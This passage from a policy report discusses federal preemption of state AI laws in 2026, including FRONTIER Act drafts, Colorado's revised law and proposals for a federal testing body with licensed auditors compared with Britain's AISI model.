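Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026. In June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. But in May Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 act, which had targeted discrimination by automated systems. The new law is based on notices to the public, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it lacked many of the old safety and testing requirements. Lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending at the time and may have contributed to the change, though businesses had been fighting the 2024 act since it passed.

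The June draft shows how a phrase that seems narrow can affect a wide range of laws. Its sponsors defined "development" as a developer's work on a model before deployment, from choosing training goals to deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Bullock expected courts to judge state laws by their effect, not their wording, following a Supreme Court ruling against California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs, which the justices said worked as an order to slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate children while describing sexual conduct. It would also have overridden some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

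The draft's own safety duties were about catastrophic risk, so parents would have lost protections and received none in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced systems, made the same objection in the report ArcaMax carried. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Bullock proposed instead to preempt state laws one issue at a time, each in exchange for a federal duty on the same issue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to this. Its sponsors limited preemption to three areas the bill regulates, and kept state rules for companies that deploy AI, state protections for minors, and state laws that apply to everyone. Some supporters still wanted state laws to stand until the federal replacements were ready, according to the press release on Capitol Releases.

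Trahan's revised version would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is difficult because a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits. A judge who gave one verdict on the whole law would again be merging separate duties, so the judge has to compare the laws one duty at a time.

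Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was now possible.

### One testing body, several regulators

Lawmakers could benefit from shared controls without writing a single rule to cover every harm. One public body would examine models, and separate laws would govern how people use them.

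The June draft was one such design. Its sponsors wanted to move CAISI out of NIST, give it $100 million a year, and let it write rules and license private auditors. Separate provisions covered duties on layoffs and cybersecurity. Bullock thought the power to write rules was the main advantage over state laws. Illinois requires audits, but its law does not explicitly provide for detailed rules. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, which would give auditors who want more business a reason to be undemanding. A federal office could set minimum standards and revoke a bad auditor's licence.

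The design has several weaknesses:

- **Penalties.** Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. A company that hired an auditor and handed over its records might have no duty to fix anything.
- **Capacity.** Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar scheme, warned that a testing requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. CAISI could hardly do so on its present budget.
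- **Private assessors.** The institute also noted that with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued the opposite in the FRONTIER Act's press release. He thought that fixed rules would fall behind and that competing verifiers would adapt.
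- **Liability.** The scheme's backstop was that companies would be liable for severe harms. The institute pointed out that its designers had stated this as a principle and had not turned it into a standard that a court could apply.

Britain's system is closer to a testing body alongside sector regulators. AISI examines models, while the regulators for data protection, equality, finance and communications each apply their own laws. An official can therefore investigate a biased hiring tool without having to consider superintelligence. But AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate, and regulators can each leave a harm to the others. Saeri and colleagues called this danger an "accountability sink", in which many bodies share a responsibility and none accepts it. Loss of control is the harm most exposed to this danger because no older regulator covers it.

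When one office handles several subjects, political damage can also spread from one to another, as the cuts to CISA showed. Giving each subject its own budget line and legal duties within the office would limit that danger. Job loss would still need a different agency.
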